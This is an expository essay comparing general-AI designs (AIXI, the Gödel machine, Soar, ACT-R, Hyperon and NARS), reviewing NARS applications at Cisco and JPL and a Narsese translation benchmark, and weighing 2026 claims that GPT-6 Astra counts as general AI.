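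The preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter say that an intelligent agent should prefer the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this argument for the measure. Both rules fit the four numbers exactly, so the preference has to come from something other than the numbers.

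One of Legg and Hutter's examples is very close to Wang's relative rationality. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. You get the note whenever you say yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is obviously the intelligent answer, but you don't know that he will shoot anyone who gives it. Someone who failed to spot the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude, as Wang would, that intelligence lies in choosing what is most likely to succeed given one's experience.

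Like AIXI, the score is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any regularity, even though nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) later explored how to turn the definition into a practical test.

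### The Gödel machine

Unlike AIXI, whose formula never changes, the Gödel machine can rewrite any of its own software, but only after proving that the change will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learner, and a program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, how it earns reward, and whatever the designers know about its environment. It makes a change, which can include replacing the proof searcher, when it finds a proof that making the change now would bring more expected reward than leaving the software alone.

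"Leaving the software alone" includes any better changes the machine might find later. Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 hours left and makes 10 deliveries an hour. One rewrite would delete the proof searcher to free up computing time and raise the rate to 12, for a total of 12,000 deliveries. If the axioms imply that 100 more hours of searching will turn up a rewrite that raises the rate to 14, the robot would make 1,000 deliveries during the search and 12,600 afterwards, for a total of 13,600. The robot can't prove that the first rewrite is better, so it keeps searching.

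Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his Gödel machine must therefore ignore some improvements, along with any that it can't prove within its time and memory.

The axioms about the environment are a bigger practical problem. To prove that a new route planner will make 14 deliveries an hour, the robot needs axioms about doors, lifts and the people who block corridors. If those axioms are false, the proof guarantees nothing. Schmidhuber allows them to be vague, for example stating only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, but weaker axioms let the machine prove fewer improvements. NARS avoids this problem by giving up proof and self-rewriting.

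### Is an unlimited ideal a useful guide?

In *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Wang says it is a mistake to always treat an AI system as an axiomatic system, a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), or a system with a model-theoretic semantics. The first point applies to the Gödel machine, which always treats its initial axioms as true, and the second applies to AIXI, which treats the agent's whole life as a single function from history to action. Wang's *Formal Models in AGI Research* (2013) concludes that mathematical logic and the theory of computation can't provide a foundation for general AI.

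AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, so it leaves out the problems a limited system spends its time on. In Hutter's code-breaking example, AIXI is given an encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it. It needs hardly any further experience to read the message, because the key already determines the answer. A real computer would have to find the prime factors of an enormous number. AIXI also never has to forget anything, choose which belief to consider next or settle for a rough answer, so its formula doesn't show how to do these things.

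Adding a time limit to AIXI afterwards doesn't help much. AIXItl still tries every possibility, but from a smaller set. In every cycle it chooses one program from a given set, which is what Wang objected to in Russell's bounded optimality.

Hutter defends the ideal because it turns a vague problem into a computational one, which researchers can then scale down even if the full computation cannot be carried out. AIXI builds on Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction, which led to the minimum description length principle, a practical method for choosing the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a scaled-down AIXI that learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. NARS, by contrast, has no theorem establishing how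 good its answers will be, either in the limit or after a given amount of time.

AIXI offers weak guidance on how to build a system, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Hutter. He notes that a robot can't start from scratch, because its battery may run flat before it learns to recharge. He also accepts that a practical system should have special-purpose algorithms from the beginning to reduce computation. Most of the work of designing a system with this built-in knowledge and these algorithms lies outside the AIXI formula.

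An ideal is more useful as a standard for judging conclusions than Wang allows. Bayes' theorem also leaves out limits on time, yet comparing NARS with it showed that abduction doesn't account for how common measles is. Even a very limited system could have reduced this error with little computation. Relative rationality takes the system's own mechanism as given, so it can't be used by itself to find such errors.

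AIXI's guarantee turned out to rule out very little, so the lack of a comparable theorem for NARS is a less serious weakness than it first appears. A more useful theorem would apply to systems with limited resources. It might state how many steps NARS needs on average to find an answer it can already derive, given its memory size and the distribution of tasks.

### Soar

Soar and ACT-R also have fixed machinery and learned contents, but unlike AIXI, they run on ordinary computers. Researchers have used Soar since 1983, and Soar's *Introduction* describes version 9.6.5 as the current one. Its skills consist of if–then rules organised around operators, which are steps such as moving to the next room or adding two numbers. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes the decision cycle in five phases:

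1. Input: new information from the sensors and long-term memories enters working memory, which holds the current situation and goals.
2. Elaboration: every rule that matches the situation fires, many of them at once. Some draw simple conclusions, some propose operators, and some say which operators are preferable.
3. Selection: a fixed procedure chooses one operator from these preferences.
4. Application: further rules carry out the operator by changing working memory or issuing a command.
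5. Output: Soar sends the commands to the motors or other modules.

An impasse arises when Soar doesn't have the knowledge to continue. There may be no proposed operator, or several with no way to choose among them. The same operator may also stay selected from one cycle to the next, either because Soar has no rules for carrying it out or because the action takes time. Soar then creates a substate, a separate workspace in which it runs the same decision cycle to resolve the impasse. A substate can reach an impasse of its own, which leads Soar to create another substate.

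A hypothetical robot has to take a parcel from the hall to the study. It normally uses a connecting door, but today the door is locked. The hall also leads to the kitchen, which has its own door to the study, and to the cellar, which is a dead end.

In Soar, the rule that proposes the connecting door could require the door to be unlocked. Once the robot senses the lock, the rule no longer matches and Soar automatically withdraws the proposal, leaving the kitchen and the cellar. If no rule says which is better, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a substate, where it can use its model of moving between rooms to simulate each choice. In the simulation, the robot can reach the study from the kitchen in one more step but cannot reach it from the cellar. Soar records a preference for the kitchen, which resolves the impasse, and the robot heads there.

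Soar then compiles this solution into a rule, a process called chunking. It traces the reasoning in the substate back to the facts about the original situation that the result depended on, and these become the conditions of the new rule. Here the rule is roughly "when in the hall and heading for the study, prefer the kitchen to the cellar". When somebody unlocks the connecting door, Soar proposes the door again, and an existing preference for the usual route would send the robot through it.

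If the robot can't sense the lock, it may do much worse. It selects the connecting door and pushes, but nothing happens, so the same operator stays selected. The usual response is to wait, because an operator also stays selected during any slow action. The designer would have to supply a rule for giving up.

Soar has other ways to learn. When its preferences don't settle a choice, it can use numerical preferences that it adjusts by reinforcement learning. A designer can therefore give the robot a rule against collisions and let it learn by trial and error how fast to approach an object. Episodic memory automatically stores a snapshot of the situation at the end of each decision, so the robot could recall where it last saw the key. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as a map, but the agent has to store each one deliberately.

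A chunk can be only as good as the reasoning that produced it. If Soar started from the false premise that the kitchen had a door to the study, its new rule would be wrong too, and the rule would not record how much evidence supported it. This matters more when the reasoning comes from outside Soar. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommender system that refers Soar's impasses to a language model and stores the answers as permanent rules. NARS could revise the same answers, though slowly, as results came in.

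### ACT-R

ACT-R was built primarily to model human thought, though some people have made practical agents with it. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) finds far more similarities than differences between the two. The most important difference is that Soar's working memory can be any size, while ACT-R's consists of a few small buffers, such as one for the goal and one for a retrieved fact. ACT-R also fires only one rule at a time, and each step represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought.

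With so little in view, ACT-R constantly has to retrieve facts from long-term memory, and it usually gets the matching fact with the highest activation. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the activation of fact i as

Ai = Bi + Σ Wj Sji

Bi = ln(Σ tk^(−d))

Bi depends on past use of the fact. Each tk is the time since the kth use, and d is a decay rate, usually 0.5. The other term adds the effect of context. Wj is the share of attention given to item j in the current goal, and Sji measures how much more likely fact i is to be needed when j is present. ACT-R also adds random noise.

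Suppose the robot last used its memory of the connecting door 1, 25 and 49 hours ago, and its memory of the route through the kitchen once, 100 hours ago. Measured in hours, the sums are 1 + 0.20 + 0.14 = 1.34 and 0.10, so the values of B are 0.29 for the usual route and −2.30 for the kitchen route. Suppose also that the lock is the only item in the goal and receives attention of 1, and that the kitchen route is twenty times more likely to be needed when the door is locked. The context then adds ln 20, or 3.00, which raises the kitchen route's activation to 0.70. If the lock doesn't change the usual route's activation of 0.29, ACT-R retrieves the kitchen route.

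Activation in ACT-R plays roughly the same role as priority in NARS, but it decays differently. With d at 0.5, the weight of a single use halves each time its age quadruples, so the decay slows over time, whereas priority loses the same proportion in every period. ACT-R also never deletes a fact, though one with very low activation may become impossible to retrieve. Its designers wanted to reproduce human memory, while NARS has to delete items to free up space.

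Utility determines which rule fires when several match. In the standard equation in recent versions, each reward changes the utility U of the rules that led to it:

U ← U + α(R − U)

R is the reward minus an amount for the time since the rule fired, and the learning rate α is often 0.2. If the robot can't sense the lock, it learns to stop trying the door in this way. If the rule for using the connecting door has a utility of 10, a rule for trying another route has a utility of 6, and each failure counts as a reward of 0, the first utility falls to 8.0, 6.4 and then 5.1. Without noise, the robot therefore changes its route after three failures. This takes no longer if the door has worked a thousand times before, whereas revision in NARS would.

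ACT-R can also merge two rules that fire one after the other. Here, "if the way is blocked, recall another route" and "follow the recalled route" could become "if the connecting door is locked, go through the kitchen", which saves a retrieval. The new rule starts with a low utility, and ACT-R usually has to create it several times before using it. Soar can use a new chunk immediately, but Laird reports that researchers had to add a similar delay to match how people learn.

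It is hard to find a definitive version of these equations. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) reports that the definition of ACT-R is spread over many articles and books, and that important parts vary between them without explanation. Older descriptions, for example, calculate a rule's utility from its chance of success and the time it takes. *ACT-R* (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, 2019) refers to the ACT-R 7 manual as the current one.

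### The same locked door in NARS

A robot running ONA could have learned about all these doors from its own trips. Suppose the connecting door has worked twenty times, and the beliefs about the two steps through the kitchen each have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. The goal and the robot's observations also have a confidence of 0.9, the threshold for acting is 0.65, and each failure counts as one unit of negative evidence.

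| Failed attempts at the connecting door | Frequency of the rule | Expectation for trying the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.80 | Just under 0.65 |

After five failures, ONA derives the subgoal of being in the kitchen. Going there has an expectation of about 0.83, so the robot takes the detour.

If the robot can sense the lock, ONA may have a rule that applies only when the door is unlocked, which gives it no reason to push a locked door. But a robot that has never encountered a locked door is likely to also have a simpler rule without that condition, supported by just as much evidence. As in Johansson's conditional task, the robot then has to fail a few times before the evidence favors the more specific rule.

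ONA is also slow to return to the old route. After somebody unlocks the door, the simpler rule stays just below the threshold, so the robot keeps going through the kitchen unless the open-door rule applies. It gets no new evidence about the connecting door until it tries the door at random or somebody gives it evidence. The Soar robot goes back as soon as it senses that the door is unlocked. An ACT-R robot that can't sense the lock falls in between, because noise in its choices occasionally makes it try the old door again.

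Soar handles this task best, mainly because its designer supplied more knowledge in advance, giving the robot a rule that required an unlocked door, a model of moving between rooms and a preference for the usual route. ONA needed sensors, operations and some practice. ONA's beliefs also carry a measure of evidence, which facts in ACT-R and Soar lack. Activation indicates how useful a fact is likely to be, but a frequently used fact can still be false.

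### Hyperon

Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, lets several methods of reasoning and learning work on one shared store of knowledge. The store is a metagraph, a network in which a link can join any number of items, including other links. Programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, are also pieces of the graph, so they can inspect and rewrite one another. Hyperon can host quite different designs, including Isaev's version of NARS.

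Goertzel's group is using Hyperon to build a cognitive architecture called PRIMUS. It reasons with PLN, the logic compared with NARS above. It also uses MOSES, which evolves small programs and uses statistics about the successful ones to choose which variants to try next. ECAN treats attention as a limited currency, with shares that add up to 1. If the garden's share rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the rest must fall from a total of 0.9 to 0.6.

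Goertzel calls the hoped-for cooperation between these methods cognitive synergy. At the locked door, one method might learn from a few attempts that pushing doesn't work, PLN could infer that the kitchen is a way round, and ECAN could direct more attention to facts about keys. Each would store its results in the graph for the others to use. In a system of separate modules, a designer would have to plan these exchanges in advance.

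The methods still need to interpret one another's results in the same way. In *ActPC-Chem*, Goertzel (2024) wants all of them to use probabilities, and considers the lack of a probabilistic meaning for NARS truth-values an obstacle to combining NARS closely with AERA. Shared probabilities would help combine systems, but they wouldn't determine which method should run next or what to do when two methods disagree. Wang's concern that the parts of a hybrid system may not cooperate in unforeseen situations applies to Hyperon until someone tests it in such situations.

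Goertzel says PRIMUS is large and complicated, with many parts only partially specified and no clear best place to start building. He therefore proposes a smaller core made of a "soup" of rules that rewrite each other, in which rules gain influence when they predict well or bring reward. Hyperon exists as software, but this core is a proposal, in a paper he calls exploratory and speculative. He illustrates the idea with a thought experiment about a virtual robot bug.

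### What each design fixes, learns and has shown

| Design | What the designer fixes | What it learns | How time limits act | What has been demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The formula, the reward and a programming language | Which programs fit its experience | Not at all; AIXItl has a limit but an impossible running time | Theorems, and small games with scaled-down versions |
| Gödel machine | Axioms, a reward and initial software | Any rewrite it can prove useful | It misses improvements that take too long to prove | A theorem that its rewrites are the best available, given its axioms |
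| Soar | The cycle and memories, plus most of the rules for each job | New rules, numerical preferences, episodes and stored facts | Rules can cut a search short and accept a worse choice | Robots, computer games and large simulations |
| ACT-R | The modules and equations, plus rules for each task | Facts, activations, utilities and merged rules | Each step and retrieval takes a set amount of simulated time | Detailed models of human behaviour and some practical agents |
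| Hyperon with PRIMUS | The graph, the language and several methods | Facts, programs and shares of attention | Items compete for a fixed total of attention | Individual methods, but not the complete design |
| NARS | The inference rules, the control mechanism, inputs and operations | Beliefs, concepts, goals and priorities | The system gives its best answer so far and forgets low-priority items | Small control and learning tasks, and some applications |

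Soar and ACT-R have the strongest practical record of the six designs. Soar agents have combined planning, language and robot control in one program, which shows that a fixed architecture can support all three. They are weaker evidence that a system can build its own knowledge from a small start, because people usually gave each agent the operators and much of the knowledge for its job. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar's rules from plain-language descriptions. This could save programmers a lot of work, but most of the agent's initial knowledge would still come from outside its own experience.

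## Applications, language-model hybrids and the research community

The two largest applications of NARS were a traffic-monitoring system built with the networking company Cisco and a driver-warning system built with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). In both, a neural network detected the objects in a scene, and NARS interpreted the scene and determined when to raise an alert.

### Streets and shop shelves at Cisco

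Hammer, Lofthouse and colleagues, in *A reasoning based model for anomaly detection in the Smart City domain*, describe a system that monitors a street through a camera on a building. The neural network YOLOv3 detects the cars, bicycles and pedestrians in each frame, and a tracking program follows them from frame to frame. The two steps take about 45 milliseconds. The system then divides the picture into a grid and turns the tracks into Narsese sentences, which give each object's type, its cell, its rough direction and whether it is close to another object. OpenNARS receives only these sentences, not the images.

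OpenNARS learned from the sentences which parts of the picture were street and which were sidewalk. The developers gave it two rules, that a place where a car appears is street and a place where a pedestrian appears is sidewalk. Every sighting adds evidence, and each cell gets the label with the higher expectation. Suppose nine cars and three pedestrians pass through a cell, and each counts as one unit of evidence. "Street" then has an expectation of 0.95 and "sidewalk" 0.88, so the cell is labeled street.

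This worked within seconds of starting, without any training on that street. But the rules only add support for a label. If twenty pedestrians cross the same cell, "sidewalk" rises to 0.98 and becomes the cell's label. The system could therefore label a popular jaywalking spot as sidewalk, and it would then not report the people crossing there.

The developers also wrote the reporting rules, which classify a pedestrian on the street as jaywalking and a pedestrian very close to a moving car as in danger. Hammer and colleagues tested both alerts on Street Scene, a public collection of street video, and say the system "had no issue identifying these cases". They don't give the number of cases or false alarms, so it is hard to tell how well the system would work for a city acting on its alerts. They left other anomalies they had in mind, such as loitering or driving against traffic, for later.

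Cisco later built its Deep Fusion Reasoning Engine partly on NARS. CRN's *Partners Can Drive Cisco's Deep Fusion Reasoning Engine Into Smart Cities* describes the engine as an early system, with pilot programmes in Europe, that Cisco expected its business partners to bring to market.

*A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (Latapie, Kilic and colleagues, 2021) describes the most informative test, in which the system had to classify rectangles in a photograph of shop shelves as shelves, products or something else. Conventional image processing found the rectangles, and NARS classified them using four human-written rules. One scene had 152 rectangles, which took 1,478 lines of Narsese to describe. NARS did badly with this much conflicting input, so the Cisco team added an attention step. It starts from a large rectangle, gives NARS only that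 rectangle and its neighbours, and repeats this for other overlapping groups. If the groups disagree about a rectangle, the system keeps the answer with the higher frequency and confidence.

| | NARS alone | NARS with Cisco's attention step |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 46% | 95% |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 30% and 85% | 88% and 100% |
| Share of products it recognised | 29% | 99% |
| Share of shelves it recognised | 19% | 88% |

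In the scene with 152 rectangles, 107 were products, so a program that called every rectangle a product would have been right 70% of the time. NARS alone averaged well below that. This is some of the best evidence available on how NARS scales, and it is discouraging, because 1,478 sentences is a small memory and NARS's own control mechanism is supposed to choose what to consider. The result with the attention step is more encouraging, because the logic and the four rules were good enough once another program had narrowed down what NARS had to consider.

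Latapie and colleagues also claim a dramatic improvement over state-of-the-art AI. The shelf test doesn't support this, since it compares the system only with a version of itself.

*Scalable Real-time Actionable Insights From Network Telemetry and Video Data* (Latapie, 2023), a later talk by the same Cisco engineer, lists the company's projects and their results. The 2018 traffic project detected jaywalking, speeding and near misses with an accuracy above 90%, although its detection of wrong-way driving was unstable. The slides don't explain how these results were measured. The talk describes only one project as fully productized, a 2020 system for counting people and recognising faces and number plates. According to the slide, the system used "no reasoning". It had about ten initial deployments before the launch failed because of privacy violations.

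The talk also included a phone app that combined ONA with object detection, speech recognition and the language model GPT-3. The app messaged John Smith if it detected a fire, and called 911 if it also detected a person. A programmer could get the same behaviour with two ordinary if–then statements.

Cisco used NARS in pilots and demonstrations, but the product that reached customers did not use it. The smart-city market was also getting worse. Vanian (2021), in *Why smart-city tech has lost its buzz*, reports that Cisco decided in December 2020 to end a separate product, its Kinetic for Cities software, as the pandemic cut city budgets.

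### Driver warnings at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

US police officers have about twice as many crashes per mile driven as the public. The US highway safety agency funded JPL to develop TruePAL, an assistant that warns police and other emergency crews of possible collisions. JPL worked with Temple University and the Miami-Dade police, according to Police1's *Could NASA's AI platform for space exploration improve officer safety?* The team built and tested TruePAL in CARLA, a driving simulator.

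In *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning*, Yun, Lu and colleagues (2022) compared three neural networks for detecting vehicles and chose YOLOv4, which recognised test vehicles from 60 metres away. Retraining it on simulator images increased that distance to 88 metres, and also limiting detection to the part of the image where vehicles were likely to be increased it to 135 metres.

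They also measured how accurately the network drew a box around each object. The score is the area shared by the network's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. Retraining raised this score from 0.31 to 0.65. For two boxes of equal size, that means the overlap grew from 47% of each box to 79%. Radar extended the system's range further, allowing the system to detect a car weaving between lanes from 181 metres.

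These figures all describe the network and the sensors. NARS received the type, position, speed and direction of each vehicle and decided when to warn the driver. One of its rules was that if a car is approaching and the system sounds an alert, there will be no crash, so when given the goal of not crashing, it sounded the alert. In one test, a weaving car came up behind a parked emergency vehicle, and the warning came 2.7 seconds before impact. A car at 60 miles an hour travels about 72 metres in that time.

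The "no crash" goal uses the notation for avoidance that Xu later showed can backfire. If the system also learned from uneventful driving that alerts are usually followed by no crash, that could lead it to sound them all the time.

One test scenario in Hahm's *Integrating and Evaluating the TruePAL AI Assistant for First Responders* checks for needless alerts by having the vehicle drive safely through a green light, when the system should stay silent. Other scenarios include speeding through a red light, approaching a junction at the same time as another emergency vehicle, and meeting a driver who doesn't give way. The complete system, which used ONA, consistently passed 21 of 25 driving tests. Hahm doesn't identify the other four, so the failures could have come from the network, the tracker or the reasoning.

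He sees explanation as an important benefit of NARS. ONA can list the premises behind each alert, translate them into English and store them for later investigation, such as after an accident. Such explanations are harder to get from a neural network, but a program with hand-written rules could also record which rule had fired. The team supplied the background knowledge, and neither paper measures whether the warnings improved with experience, which is where NARS should have an advantage over fixed rules.

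TruePAL remained a prototype at this stage. *TruePAL* (Chow, Huyen and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulation results as preliminary, and Hahm leaves tests in real vehicles to a possible second phase. He expected the move to real vehicles to need few changes apart from retraining the network on real images. That seems optimistic, because real sensors would also give NARS more wrong or missing input than a simulator does.

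### Language models that write Narsese

Typing Narsese by hand is slow, but a language model can translate ordinary English into it. NarsGPT, by Isaev and Hammer, combines a language model with NARS. According to the Temple AGI Team, a GPT model can either translate English into Narsese for an existing reasoner or be part of the implementation of NARS itself. NarsGPT keeps what it learns in long-term memory, so it can use a fact in a later conversation.

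In April 2026, Wang and his doctoral student Mina Gabriel released a benchmark for translating English into Narsese. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* presents 1,000 short reasoning problems in English. Each has a version in first-order logic (the standard formal language of mathematics), a Narsese program, and an answer of True, False or Uncertain.

| Difficulty | Reasoning steps | Training problems | Test problems |
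|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–2 | 300 | 100 |
| Medium | 3–5 | 250 | 50 |
| Hard | 6–9 | 250 | 50 |

In one problem, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and anyone who does both is artistic. The question is whether Jasiah is not innovative, and the answer is Uncertain because no premise mentions innovation.

A system taking the test receives only the English and has to produce a Narsese program. ONA runs the program for 20 working cycles and then answers the question. A frequency of at least 0.50 counts as True, and one of at most 0.05 counts as False. Anything in between, or no answer, counts as Uncertain.

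Gabriel and Wang built the reference programs by compiling the logical version of each problem. They kept only the problems that ONA answered as expected, so ONA scores 100% on the reference programs by construction, and the benchmark measures how well a model translates rather than how well ONA reasons.

The filter could also leave too many hard problems whose answer is Uncertain. When ONA fails to find a long chain of reasoning in 20 cycles, the filter removes the problem if its answer is True but keeps it if its answer is Uncertain, because giving no answer then counts as correct.

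Some uses of "or" will also be missing. The compiler turns "if Ann is at home, she is cooking or reading" into two rules, one concluding that she is cooking and the other that she is reading. Given that she is at home, the correct answer to whether she is cooking is Uncertain, but the program would output True, so the filter would remove the problem.

Most seriously, the benchmark excludes problems where NARS differs from classical logic, so the remaining problems mostly cover the part of NARS that agrees with an ordinary theorem prover. For example, given that all members may enter and that Ann may enter, the classical answer to whether Ann is a member is Uncertain. NARS can conclude by abduction that she is a member, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.45. The benchmark ignores confidence, so it would count this conclusion as True and remove the problem because the two answers don't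 match.

The paper reports no scores for the full task. As a first experiment, Gabriel and Wang trained Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, to choose among the three answers directly from the English, without writing any Narsese. They call its behaviour "encouraging" but give no accuracy figure. They also don't say how many problems the filter removed, though that number would have been a useful measure of ONA.

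It isn't always clear which component of these hybrids does the reasoning. In the Phi-2 experiment, the language model does all of it. In the full design, ONA draws the conclusion, but only after the language model has done the difficult work of interpreting the sentences. If the language model translates "only members may enter" as "all members may enter", ONA will reason correctly from the wrong premise.

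A simple way to find out what ONA contributes is to replace it. The benchmark's problems came from a project that used conventional theorem provers to check the logic, so such a prover could answer the formal versions without NARS. The language model could also try to answer alone. ONA would be most likely to show an advantage on problems this benchmark doesn't include, such as weighing conflicting reports that arrive over several weeks, without rereading everything.

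### Wang's group and the people around it

According to Wang's *Curriculum Vitae*, he taught at Peking University from 1986 to 1991, before his doctorate at Indiana. He then spent about five years at software companies, joined Temple in 2001, and has held a teaching-track post there since 2008. His books in English are *Rigid Flexibility* (2006) and *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (2013, with a second edition in 2025). He has also written two in Chinese, *An Outline of Intelligence Theory* (2022) and *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation* (2026).

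Wang's small group, the Temple AGI Team, lists him and five doctoral students, along with three who have graduated, Hammer (2021), Xiang Li (2021) and Isaev (2025). NARS has been open source since 2008, and outside contributors have also been important. Lofthouse, who helped write both OpenNARS and ONA, worked from his own company. Others have written versions for the Unity game engine and in Swift, Prolog and Python.

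The wider community formed at about the same time. Wang and Goertzel helped organise a workshop on general AI in 2006 and edited a book together in 2007. The first Conference on Artificial General Intelligence followed in Memphis in 2008, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published its first volume in 2009. Many papers on NARS appeared at the conference or in the journal.

The conference is still small. The preface to the 2023 proceedings reports 72 submissions, apparently a record, of which the committee accepted 36. The preface attributes the interest partly to language models. The sponsors were Cisco, the research centre Digital Futures, and two organisations associated with Goertzel, SingularityNET and TrueAGI.

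That conference took place in Stockholm, which had become a second centre for NARS. By 2022 Hammer was working in Stockholm University's psychology department, where Johansson was using ONA to study learning. Digital Futures also hosted Wang for three months that autumn. Cisco's list of university partners includes Temple, Stockholm and Reykjavik, where Thórisson's group developed AERA. The same few people therefore repeatedly appear as co-authors, editors and reviewers of one another's work. This has kept the research going for a long time, but it means outsiders have tested relatively little of it.

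New students continue to take up NARS. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence Projects* (2026) lists 21 projects from Wang's spring course. Six have NARS in the title, including a medical diagnosis recommender, a tool for choosing basketball players and a study of how NARS handles contradictions. Several others are about language models or agents.

### Why the programme stayed small

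A slide in Latapie's 2023 talk lists a "lack of good ground truth datasets for AGI" as a reason hybrid AI hadn't caught on, and Cisco planned to create its own datasets and leaderboards. NARS has few benchmark results that outsiders could compare with those of other systems. The traffic study gives no error rate, TruePAL has 25 test cases, and the Narsese benchmark has no published score. This is partly a choice, since Wang doubts that any single set of problems can measure intelligence. But researchers could still have measured how many jaywalkers the traffic system missed.

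Narsese itself puts some people off. This is Cisco's rule for calling the emergency services when the app has seen a fire and then a person:

`<(<fire --> [seen]> &/ <person --> [seen]>) =/> <{911} --> [call]>>.`

In *DriftScript*, the independent researcher Seamus Brady argues that this notation discourages experiments and limits the use of NARS to specialists. His language replaces the symbols with words such as "believe" and "predict", then compiles the result into ordinary Narsese. The DriftScript versions of 15 sample programs used 36% fewer symbol characters and 8 different symbols instead of 20, but were 68% longer. Brady did not test whether people found them easier to read. Notation is probably a minor reason for the limited use of NARS, since programmers learn difficult notations when the results are worth it, as Cisco's engineers did with Narsese.

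Money is a more plausible explanation. A teaching-track post usually leaves less time for research, and a group with five doctoral students can't build and test much at once. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes billions of dollars invested by people who hope to reach general AI through language models. A young researcher who wants a job, large computers and papers that get noticed has good reasons to work on language models instead.

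But CSET also finds that significant resources in China go to approaches to general AI other than scaling, so alternatives can attract support. NARS also had a wealthy partner in Cisco, which worked with it for about five years, had its own engineers and customers, and wanted it to succeed. Latapie and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they had run into "stumbling blocks" handling large datasets in real time, so they added their own framework around the reasoner. Lack of money can't fully explain this difficulty, because it arose while Cisco was supporting the work.

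The remaining possibility is that the method is weaker, at least in its present form. The shelf test and the mixed results against basic reinforcement learning both support this. Language models attracted investment largely because they kept improving as developers added data and computing power. Nobody has published results showing that NARS improves in the same way, and in the shelf test it did worse with more input. Weak results and a shortage of money reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Still, Cisco's attention step doubled the accuracy without changing the logic, so better control might improve NARS a great deal, and a small group could work on that.

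### Has general AI already arrived?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that the model qualified as general AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which is linked to the conference and the journal, responded with a review of the evidence a week after the release.

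The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and concludes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Researchers have proposed many tests, including Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the "employment test", in which it has to do ordinary human jobs. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a set of ten very different tasks and would treat success in eight as strong evidence of generality.

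The review compares Astra with these proposals and finds the evidence incomplete. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and did very well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It scored 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating work. The review's evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities.

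It also separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society treats this as evidence about OpenAI's progress, but not necessarily about Astra. That is fair, although someone who wants to know whether general AI exists may care less about which model qualifies.

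Many people in this community have spent their careers on approaches other than language models, so they have a reason to be sceptical of them. Goertzel (2023) argues in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that improving language models step by step is not a practical route to human-level AI with the computing power anyone could realistically obtain. He traces many of their weaknesses to their architecture. Latapie and colleagues, including Wang and Thórisson, repeat the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of scaling up language models to reach intelligence with building high-altitude planes to reach the moon.

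Wang's own criticism focuses on reasoning. In *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning* (2025), he notes that a model may solve a problem and then fail after a minor change to it. He also acknowledges that the next version usually fixes some of these failures, which makes it hard to tell a fundamental limit from a temporary one. A year later, he and Gabriel still described language models as unreliable at reasoning that needs explicit symbolic structure and many steps.

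Astra's FrontierMath score is hard to reconcile with that description, because research-level mathematics problems usually require long chains of exact reasoning. Wang's objection to separating training from work is more convincing, since the scores in the AGI Society's review don't measure whether Astra would get better at a job after doing it for a year.
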